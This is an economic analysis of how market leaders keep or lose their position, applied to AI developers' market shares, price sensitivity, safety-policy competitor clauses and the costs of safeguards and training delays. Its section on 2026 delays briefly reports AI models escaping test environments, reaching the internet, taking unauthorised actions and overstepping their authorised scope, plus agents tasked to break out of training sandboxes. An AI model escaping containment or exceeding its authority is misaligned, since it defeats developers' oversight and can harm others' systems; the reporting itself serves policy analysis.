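Towns are much harder to move than traders' orders. Michaels and Rauch (2014), in *Resetting the Urban Network*, compare Britain and France after the fall of the Western Roman Empire. Town life ended for a time in Britain but continued in France, so Britain's later towns could grow on new sites. In the Middle Ages, French towns were more often on Roman sites than British ones.

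*stickiness of cities* (gaddeswarup, 2017) quotes a summary of a study of French and British cities. According to the summary, 16 of France's 20 largest cities are on or near the site of a Roman town, compared with two of Britain's 20 largest. In 1700, when sea trade was very important, 87% of Britain's urban population lived in towns with access to the sea, and 56% of France's did.

Britain is an island, so its towns would tend to be nearer the sea. The stronger evidence is that towns without coastal access grew more slowly in both countries between 1200 and 1800. Michaels and Rauch conclude that many French towns were stuck in poor locations because of their history. They compare only two countries, which differed in many ways besides what happened to their Roman towns. They also measure slower growth, which is hard to convert into a percentage increase in a firm's costs. Their result still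 shows that a disadvantage can last for centuries when moving would require thousands of people to rebuild in the same new place.

Bleakley and Lin (2012), in *Portage and Path Dependence*, studied American towns that had lost their original advantage. Boats travelling inland had to stop at rapids and waterfalls, where people carried the goods overland to the next stretch of water. Towns such as Richmond in Virginia and Augusta in Georgia grew up there. Canals and railways made the carrying unnecessary in the nineteenth century. Bleakley and Lin found that the old carrying places are still more densely populated than other places along the same rivers and the same line of falls, with no sign that the difference is fading.

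Once the falls stopped mattering, the carrying places may have been no worse than other sites nearby, so their persistence isn't evidence that people live in the wrong place. The study therefore shows that an advantage can outlast its cause, but not how large a disadvantage it can overcome. Similarly, an AI developer might get ahead through an early discovery that all its rivals now share. Its lead can continue if it has attracted enough customers and partners in the meantime.

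### Low costs and few customers

Factories allow a more direct measure of cost. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2016), in *The Slow Growth of New Plants*, used American census records for plants that make simple products such as concrete and ice. The records include physical quantities as well as revenue, so the researchers could separate a plant's efficiency from its prices. New plants were about as efficient as established ones, but they sold much less, and the gap closed slowly. Plants built up their customer base mainly through their own past sales, and less through age alone.

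Under these conditions, an incumbent with a small overhead could keep a large share for years, even in a market for a plain product like ice. However, Foster and colleagues infer a plant's customer base from the sales that its price doesn't explain. That measure reflects buyers' habits and relationships, but also anything else that helps a plant sell, such as a good location.

Ready-mixed concrete hardens in the truck, so each plant can sell only to nearby building sites. Where construction is dense, builders can choose among many plants. In *Market Structure and Productivity* (2004), Syverson found that plants in those areas were more efficient on average and closer to one another in efficiency, because fewer high-cost plants survived there than in areas where builders had less choice.

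Efficient plants are unlikely to have caused the dense construction, since concrete is a small part of the cost of a building and cheap local concrete does not lead people to build a city. The study is good evidence that the number of alternatives affects how large a cost disadvantage a producer can survive, although concrete has no network effect and distance protects its plants from competitors.

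Producers in ordinary industries can survive with large disadvantages. Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets almost twice as much output from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Some of that gap reflects unmeasured differences in price and quality, but a 10% overhead would still be small by comparison. Selection works more slowly in most industries than Alchian's argument suggests, with or without increasing returns.

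### A rival one click away

People can switch search engines without travelling or paying. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with American desktop users to find out why so many of them use Google instead of Microsoft's Bing. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points, so the small effort of changing a setting explains little of Google's lead.

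Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to try Bing for two weeks. Afterwards, 33% of those who had accepted preferred to keep using it. The researchers changed the default to Bing for another group, and many people never changed it back. Allcott and colleagues estimate that correcting people's beliefs about quality and removing the other obstacles to choice would raise Bing's share by 15 percentage points.

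Most of the people who tried Bing went back to Google, so the experiment doesn't show that a worse product was holding the market. It also lasted only weeks and left out phones. Still, it identifies a way leaders are protected that Arthur's model leaves out, which is that people hold a mistaken opinion of a rival they have never tried and don't reconsider it. Asking them to choose changes little because they rely on that opinion, but having them use the rival for a while changes more. A lower-cost rival in AI might therefore gain more from a free trial than from advertising its price.

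### What set off each change

In software, the leader changed when customers were already choosing a new product. They could switch to a better rival whenever they bought a new version, and the arrival of Windows gave the whole market a reason to choose again at about the same time. Microsoft released Windows 3.0, the first version to sell in large numbers, in 1990. People who moved to it from DOS wanted new programs, and the makers of Lotus and WordPerfect were late with good Windows versions. Switching was also easier because Excel could read Lotus files and Windows could run DOS programs. David Reibstein, in his commentary on the study, noted that Tellis and colleagues had picked products that people often upgrade. Leaders would probably last longer in markets where people rarely buy again.

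Trading in the Bund grew more than tenfold during the 1990s, so by 1997 most of it was new. A lead among the customers of 1991 gave LIFFE little protection unless it also won those who came later. Betamax similarly lost its lead before most households had bought a video recorder. In a fast-growing market, an incumbent's position is less secure than its current share suggests.

Britain's towns left their Roman sites only after a collapse that competitors could not have caused. France had no such collapse, and its towns stayed on their Roman sites for more than a thousand years, although better sites were available on the coast. The cases differ mainly in how many people had to switch together. One office could replace Lotus with Excel on its own, particularly once the files were compatible, and one trading firm could join DTB while keeping its place in London.

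The usual figures can mislead an incumbent about a coming change. DTB's share of trading was about 30% in both 1992 and 1996. Its membership was the better signal because it climbed steadily, with no sudden break when the trading moved. LIFFE's own membership gave no warning. It stayed between 141 and 156 throughout the contest because firms that had moved their Bund trading to Frankfurt remained members in London, where they traded other things.

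LIFFE restructured its fees in March 1998, when DTB already had more of the trading in Bund futures, and went fully electronic in 1999, after it had lost the contract. Adopting its rival's way of trading removed the extra cost of the floor and allowed LIFFE to survive as an exchange, but it happened too late for LIFFE to keep the Bund contract.

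## Market data on AI models, 2023 to 2026

The London exchange LIFFE kept most of the trading in Bund futures for about seven years after a cheaper rival arrived. The most capable AI model usually holds that position for a few weeks, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, still leads counts of consumer use almost four years later. An incumbent with a value overhead could lose its lead within weeks or keep it for years, depending on which customers it serves and which sources of increasing returns protect it.

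### Where a leader's advantage could come from

An AI assistant, unlike a telephone, doesn't become more useful when a friend starts using it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) cites earlier predictions of minimal network effects and low switching costs in this market. To keep its place, a leader would therefore have to rely on usage data, stored user history, integration with its customers' business, distribution, or scale in computing.

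Usage data may help a leader through a form of learning by doing. A developer with more users collects more questions, corrections and ratings, and uses them to train a better model, which attracts more users and so more data. This protects the leader only if extra data keeps improving the model and rivals can't get the same improvement another way.

A larger AI service learns from user votes faster than a smaller one, but both can learn the same thing. If 51% of users prefer the newer of two versions of a model, a developer needs about 10,000 votes to detect this with reasonable confidence. If one user in a hundred votes, a service with a million daily users collects that many votes in a day, and one with 100 million collects them in about 15 minutes. The larger service has a more lasting advantage with rare questions, which the smaller one may never see.

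Rivals can also learn from the leader's answers by *distillation*, which means training one model on the output of another. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that this has become harder for models that write software by themselves. Those models depend most on the practice tasks they are trained on, which developers can easily hide. But a developer can build practice tasks without having many users, so their importance favours the best-funded firm more than the most popular one. ChatGPT has had the most users throughout, but OpenAI's models have not pulled steadily away from the rest, which they should have done if usage data decided quality.

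Stored history is a switching cost that grows each month, as the assistant remembers more of a user's projects and preferences.

Integration works similarly for companies. The economist Frank Nagle, quoted in Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, says that firms build a whole ecosystem around one model and would find it costly to leave. The protection this gives the model's provider is probably still weak, because most firms have built little so far. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026), as quoted by the blogger asator in *KI ist anders*, says that the applications that turn AI models into usable products are still at an early stage in all but a few industries.

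Distribution helps any company that already has an audience, including a challenger. Google could offer its assistant, Gemini, to people who already used its other products. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026), this was a decisive factor in Gemini's growth.

Scale spreads the very large fixed cost of training over more users. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) describes training runs that keep thousands of specialised chips busy for weeks or months, which few firms can afford. But a large user base can also become a burden. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits because demand had outgrown its computing capacity.

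### How often the lead changes

Developers used to hold the lead in AI capability for much longer than they do now. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the longer working-paper version of the 2026 article, uses benchmark scores to show that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were each the most capable model for about a year. From about April 2024 other developers began to take the lead, usually by a small margin and not for long. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in the capability lead from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A safeguard that delays a release by seven weeks therefore delays it by about as long as a typical lead.

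Usage moves almost as fast among software developers. Many of them reach AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects a program to hundreds of models and charges by the *token*, a unit of text roughly as long as a word. In December 2025 the ten most used models on OpenRouter had about 60% of all tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that the same ten had about 30% in September and 20% a month or so earlier. In February 2025 none of them had been released yet.

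Several developers also held the lead during 2025. Anthropic's share reached 50% early in the year, after it released new versions of its model Claude. Google then took the lead, with just above 40% by the middle of the year. In late August, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap model for programming, and soon gained a large share.

However, turnover among models overstates how often customers switch developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous version fell by nearly as much as use of the new one rose, and use of other developers' models hardly changed. Anthropic had replaced its own product, as Gillette did with its razors. According to MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, Fradkin and his coauthors find that a new model seldom draws its users from another developer.

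A developer loses the lead mostly by missing new demand. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, reports that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 3.2 trillion tokens in August 2025 to 9.9 trillion in February 2026. A developer that began with half the market, kept all of that use and won none of the growth would have ended with a 16% share.

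Grok Code Fast 1 is the closest example in these data of a lower-cost rival. Programmers had widely preferred Anthropic's models until it arrived. When it was released, Demirer and colleagues saw no immediate fall in the use of other models, but they saw an unusual jump in total use. An incumbent that watched only its own sales could have missed the change, much as LIFFE's membership figures showed no sign of trouble. The comparison is imperfect because xAI's model was much cheaper for several reasons unrelated to safeguards.

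OpenRouter's data also cover the part of the market where switching is easiest. Its customers are disproportionately young companies, and about half of their tokens go to programming. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handles just under 1% of the market for running AI models. Large companies and consumers probably switch models more slowly.

### ChatGPT's share, counted five ways

Figures for ChatGPT's consumer share from the same year range from under half to over four-fifths, mostly because each firm counts different things.

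The Smith School describes a study of mobile apps worldwide from May 2023 to December 2025, which gave ChatGPT about 79% of the market. Apptopia, which also tracks apps, put ChatGPT's share at 69.1% in January 2025 and 45.3% a year later, according to Nolan's *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (2026). Similarweb counts visits made through a web browser, and Infobae gives its figures for September 2026. The marketing agency Graphite used Similarweb's data to estimate that ChatGPT had more than 81% of browser and app sessions combined (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). A Russian article, *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026), adds the rivals' shares. For businesses, Nolan cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic.

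| What is counted | Period | ChatGPT or OpenAI | Gemini or Google | Claude or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App use (Smith School) | May 2023 to December 2025 | About 79% | About 12% | Under 1% |
| App use (Apptopia) | January 2026 | 45.3% | 25.2% | Not given |
| Browser visits (Similarweb) | September 2026 | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Browser and app sessions (Graphite) | July to September 2026 | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% |
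| Business customers (Menlo Ventures) | Reported February 2026 | 25% | About 20% | About a third |

Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had 61 billion sessions in September, about ten times the 5.9 billion browser visits that Similarweb counted. Both figures can be right because most sessions take place in the app, and someone who opens it ten times a day adds ten sessions. Neither measure covers assistants built into other products, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Word or Excel, so both understate usage for firms that distribute their AI that way.

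Estimates of the trend also differ. ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell from 71.8% to 56.4% in the eleven months to September 2026. In June, the app-tracking company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT below half of the assistant market for the first time (Ubergizmo, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Loses Majority AI Assistant Market Share*, 2026), though it still had more than a billion monthly users (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). By contrast, Graphite's estimate shows ChatGPT's sessions up almost 20% by the autumn, after seven flat months.

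In the counts that show ChatGPT losing share, it has lost few users. Its browser visits rose slightly between January and September 2026, from 5.7 to 5.9 billion a month, while Gemini's and Claude's grew several times faster. The Smith School's researchers found that every major launch up to the end of 2025 coincided with growth across the whole market. That growth also limits how long an incumbent can rely on its existing users. Sessions on the six services Graphite covers grew by 37% in a year. An incumbent with 81% of sessions that kept them all but won none of the growth would have 59% a year later.

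OpenAI's position with businesses is much weaker. It ranked behind Anthropic in Menlo Ventures' survey and fourth by tokens in Lisk's OpenRouter data, after Google, xAI and Anthropic. Having the most popular assistant evidently does little to win customers who connect to a model from their own software.

Developers rank differently again by spending. Nagle and Yue estimate that in one week of September 2025, Anthropic took $2.7 million of the roughly $4.3 million that customers spent through OpenRouter on the ten largest developers' models, while OpenAI took about $360,000. In the Smith School's study, Claude earned over 40 times as much revenue per app user as Gemini, although fewer than 1% of app users used Claude. A developer can therefore lead in revenue with far fewer users than its rivals, and it pays its overhead out of revenue.

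### Using several models at once

Estimates of multi-homing depend on whom researchers survey. Apptopia found that one AI user in five uses several apps. Awan and colleagues surveyed members of online technology groups and found that 82% had used at least two assistants in the past six months. Their sample was small and four in five respondents used AI daily, so Apptopia's figure is a better guide to the public.

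The survey contains one sign of an early leader's advantage. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit. The gap may also exist because people who began with ChatGPT and disliked it had probably already left.

Demirer and colleagues studied companies' use of AI models with records from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The share of firms using a single model fell from over 75% in mid-2023 to just over half in June 2025, but most firms that used several still put more than 90% of their use on one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms are mainly trying models out and don't depend on several at once.

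These records can't show how loyal firms are to a developer, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure in those years were OpenAI's. A firm that tried two of them counts as multi-homing even if it never used another developer's models. On OpenRouter, where customers can choose among all the main developers, Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once.

If firms do concentrate their use on one model, the incumbent benefits only until they decide to switch. A firm with 95% of its use on one model and 5% on another has already connected to the second, knows its quality and has cleared it through security checks, so moving the other 95% takes far less work than adopting a new model. The Bund traders who belonged to both exchanges were in the same position.

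### Paying six times as much

The strongest evidence that AI customers tolerate higher prices comes from their choice between open and closed models. The developer of an *open* model publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. A *closed* model is available only from its developer and licensed partners.

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much on average. (Eastwood gives average prices per million tokens of $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, a ratio of eight.) Open models scored about 90% as well as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science questions. Some customers paid more for a closed model even though an open one did better on benchmarks. Nagle and Yue calculate that if all such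 customers had moved to the better open model, average prices would have fallen by over 70%.

Nagle and Yue also measured how long the best open model takes to match the best closed one, using a method inspired by Epoch AI's work. On the science test, the average delay roughly halved in a year, from 27 weeks in early 2024 to 17 in late 2024 and 13 in early 2025. This delay may reflect the incumbent's head start.

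*Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) lists several possible explanations, including switching costs, trust in established brands, ignorance of the newest open models, and the contractual assurances that closed developers can give. These have different implications for an incumbent. Ignorance wears off, as it did for many of the Google users whom researchers paid to try Bing. Trust and legal assurances can last, and safeguards may help support them.

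A simpler explanation is that closed models are better in ways that benchmarks miss. Interconnects argues that many of the leading developers' most impressive improvements don't appear in public tests. If so, customers were paying for quality, and Nagle and Yue's figures overstate the effect of habit. A combination of quality and habit seems most likely. The high price persisted on OpenRouter, where changing models is easy, so switching costs alone can't explain it.

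Customers' willingness to pay also proved less stable than it looked in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that open models had 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. The investor Tunguz later put the share at 69.1% in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. These counts aren't strictly comparable, since Nagle and Yue's figures for the summer of 2025 are lower than Demirer and colleagues' for the same months, and Tunguz includes only tokens he could assign to a named model. But the rise to over two-thirds is too large for differences in method to explain.

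Closed developers may still have received most of the money. If their models still cost six times as much per token, 30.9% of the tokens would bring in about 73% of the spending. The customers who left were probably those with the least demanding work. Demirer and colleagues show that in late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search-engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank well). An incumbent competes mainly on price for translation customers and has more room to charge higher prices for search-engine optimisation.

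### Why the price gap is not a cost gap

Several companies can run the same open model, and competition among them keeps its price close to the cost of the computing. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was available from 16 companies. The price of a closed model also has to cover research, training the next model, and profit, so the sixfold price does not prove that customers will bear a sixfold overhead.

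Suppose a closed model costs as much to run as an open one, $0.23 per million tokens, and sells for $1.86. Safeguards that add 10% to the running cost would then add 2.3 cents per million tokens, a little over 1% of the price. That is small compared with the premium customers paid, but a developer that spends part of the premium on safeguards has less to spend on its next model. Because the lead lasts about seven weeks, developing the next model is the riskiest expense to cut.

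Open models also cost more to make than their prices suggest. Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* argues that if developers trained open models by distilling closed ones, closed developers have in effect paid part of the open models' cost. It adds that Chinese developers probably receive state support, though outsiders can't tell how much. Jamison and Yu's *Competing for the Future of AI* (2026) estimates that the short-term benefits of publishing a model cover less than half of its immediate cost, so developers must be counting on later gains.

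A rival priced at $0.23 may therefore be selling below its full cost. The incumbent has some hope, because the rival's backers could lose patience. But selling below cost is also how a sponsored technology wins a market in Katz and Shapiro's model, and the incumbent can't outlast the rival through efficiency alone while backers cover the rival's losses.

### What a 10% higher price would lose

An early leader with higher costs needs to know how many customers it would lose by raising its price slightly. Lisk estimated this for groups of models on OpenRouter, such as one developer's flagship models or its low-cost ones. On average, a 10% price rise went with a loss of about 7% of usage, so revenue would rise slightly. Under a different assumption about total market size, the loss was about 10%.

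Lisk also estimated that when prices change, customers are about 15 times more likely to move between two closed products, or between two open ones, than from one kind to the other. An incumbent with a closed model should therefore worry more about a closed rival that charges 10% less than about an open one that charges 85% less. Even the threat from the closed rival looks small in these estimates, since a 10% cut in its price would reduce the use of a typical closed product by only a little over 1%.

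These estimates probably understate how much customers respond to price, which makes a leader with higher costs look safer than it is. Closed developers hardly ever change a model's price, so Lisk had to use changes in a group's average price, which also moves when customers switch between models inside the group. The estimates cover week-to-week reactions over six months, and a company might take a year to act on a price difference of 10%. If customers cared so little about price, developers would also do better to raise their prices, and they evidently don't.

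Demirer and colleagues compared companies that run the same open model. A company that raised its price by 10% lost about 10% of its usage, even though customers could get the identical model elsewhere. Speed and reliability vary between these companies, and OpenRouter itself directs some requests to the cheapest supplier. Still, most usage stayed after a modest price increase, even in the part of the market that most resembles a commodity.

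Customers react much faster to a better model. Usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost at once when its successor came out at the same price. This suggests that a developer loses little in the short run if its safeguards only raise its price by a few percent or reduce its margin. If they make its model noticeably worse or delay its release by weeks, it risks missing the new customers who decide the next year's market shares.

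### When customers choose a developer for its values

Some of the overhead may also attract customers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made an agreement with the department, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave OpenAI. Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store. The Smith School's Daniel McCarthy, a co-author of the study of app data, says millions of users moved towards Claude, though the number of active OpenAI users stayed about the same because the publicity also drew in new ones.

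The episode is the clearest case in these data of a developer's values affecting its share, and here they raised it. The size of the effect is hard to separate from other events. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had advertised Claude during the Super Bowl as an assistant without advertisements, just as ChatGPT was introducing them. Similarweb's figures show Claude's share of browser visits rising from 2.3% in October 2025 to 9.6% in September 2026, but they don't measure how much of that rise came from the dispute.

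Other values put customers off. Awan and colleagues found that false answers and content filtering were the two most common complaints about every assistant in their survey, and that Grok users chose it largely for its looser content rules. A developer can lose one large contract over a refusal that the public admires, but refusals during everyday work annoy thousands of people a day.

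## How AI developers treat safety costs when rivals are close

A developer has a commercial reason to keep its values when customers reward them, as some did after Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense. Values that only help its rivals are harder to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for that situation, and in 2026 both had to decide how much delay to accept while competitors were at most months behind.

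### The competitor clauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This requirement applied regardless of what other developers did. In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, the promises to delay depend on where competitors stand (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

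| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead with a "highly capable" model | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Every competitor with such a model is careful | "strong evidence" that all of them can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it can |
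| A competitor has a better safeguard | Anthropic could adopt it at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost" | "A significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

In the February wording, a highly capable model is one that could make two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. Anthropic has since changed its threshold for automated AI research, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's version 3.4 of July 2026 still has an appendix on competitors.

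The table doesn't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, when a delay would hurt it most. Even when Anthropic leads, delaying shrinks its lead and can end its duty to delay. If it is twelve weeks ahead and counts any lead over eight weeks as significant, it must hold back a dangerous model for up to four weeks, after which the duty ends even if the safeguards aren't ready. The median lead in AI capability has been about seven weeks, so the duty may seldom begin.

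Anthropic defends the change as the answer to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused alone, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is Alchian's selection argument, made by a firm that expects selection to work against it. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge in anticipation. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports.

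A second reason was that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, explains that reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The cost was zero until the company declared a threshold reached, and could then become very large.

People who followed the policy closely disagree about how much the revision changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an EA Forum post by someone who pushed for the revision, points out that Anthropic could always rewrite its rules and had warned that it might if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one is a massive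 change. The commenter seems right about the wording, but the post is right that the old promise wasn't binding, since nobody outside the company could have enforced it.

OpenAI had written a competitor clause ten months earlier. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the trigger is that another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI then "may adjust" its own requirements, on four conditions. It would:

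- "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed"
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements
- check that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective"

The clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2025). Its conditions do prevent OpenAI from weakening its safeguards quietly, but the condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet as rivals become more careless. If a dangerous system is already on sale, a slightly less guarded one adds little risk. If "more protective" means more protective than the rival, and the rival's safeguards add 2 to the cost of an answer, OpenAI could cut the cost of its own from 10 to 3 and still comply. If other developers adopted the same clause, the least careful developer with a high-risk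 system would then set the level of safeguards for all of them.

### Measured costs of safeguards and safety training

Anthropic has promised to keep some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including classifiers that screen for help with chemical and biological weapons. These cost little compared with a delay, and their cost is falling. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an early version added 23.7% to the cost of running a model and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues reported cutting the extra computing to about 1% and the refusals to about 0.05%. Amodei's figure of 5% falls between the two cost figures. All of these are Anthropic's own measurements.

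Estimates of how much safety training reduces a model's ability vary widely. In *STAR-1* (2025), Wang and colleagues trained open reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen safety examples. The models' safety scores rose by 40% on average, and their reasoning scores fell by 1.1%. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues found much larger losses. Reasoning accuracy fell by about 7% with one set of training examples and about 31% with another, which taught the model to refuse harmful requests outright. The second set was also far better at stopping harmful answers.

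The training method evidently matters a great deal, though part of the spread may come from the two teams' different models and tests. Both teams also added safety training to finished open models from early 2025. A large developer can build it into the whole process and would probably lose less. Most customers would not notice a 1% loss, but a 31% loss would put a leading model behind its rivals at release.

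### Delays in 2026

Neither kind of measurement covers delay, which was the main cost the two companies accepted in 2026.

| Period | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its model Mythos | About four months | Anthropic's mission |
| August | OpenAI | Part of its frontier training | About two weeks | A model had escaped its test environment |
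| Summer | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, one involving Mythos 5 |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date | The model overstepped its authority in tests |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

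Three of these six delays, including OpenAI's in September, followed an accident. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes the August pause as a response to the escape, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links Anthropic's summer pause to unauthorised actions by its own models. A firm whose product has broken into other people's computers has to stop and repair it, whatever its values. The cancelled release followed a failed internal test. Reuters reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

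OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI describes its new offline environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, said they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

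Anthropic's delay of its next model is better evidence of a firm accepting a disadvantage for its values, because no incident forced it. The company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Amodei considers six weeks a lot when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Smaller-scale research continues, which will recover some of the lost time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

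Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts. It adds that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so the products that currently earn money arrived on time. Both objections are fair, but the delay is probably real, because the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would expose the company to lawsuits. Anthropic will bear the cost of the delay in 2027.

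### Fourteen days alone, ninety together

In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers slow down together. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Shared limits on the pace of progress would need other companies to agree, and some forms of agreement would need government support because they are legally difficult. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, lets readers compare what Anthropic will do alone with what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same.

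Anthropic is trying out, on its own, a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The law that Amodei wants would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The shared wait is four to six times as long. The two rules aren't identical, and trials tend to start small, but the difference fits a firm that worries about falling behind. If every developer waits, none loses its place by doing so, much like when the southern American railways changed gauge together.

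The agreement would still not cover developers beyond the reach of American law. Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind. If each 90-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 90 days, two generations would use up a six-month lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier," Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. OpenAI's leaders responded to Amodei's essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

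### Revenue before and after

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites Bloomberg's third-quarter figure of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. OpenAI's revenue is known only from press reports. In August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* put it at an annual rate of over $40 billion. On 29 September, Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

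| Developer | Period in 2026 | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January to March | About $4.7 billion | Calculated from the figures below |
| Anthropic | April to June | About $11.6 billion | Calculated from 45% growth in the next quarter |
| Anthropic | July to September | $16.8 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI | Mid-August | Over $40 billion a year | Press report |
| OpenAI | Late September | Near $70 billion a year | Unnamed sources |

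Anthropic's revenue grew about two and a half times from the first quarter to the second, then by less than half in the quarter when it paused training. OpenAI paused training twice in that same quarter, and its revenue apparently grew by about 70% in under seven weeks. Taken naively, these figures suggest that pausing harmed Anthropic and helped OpenAI.

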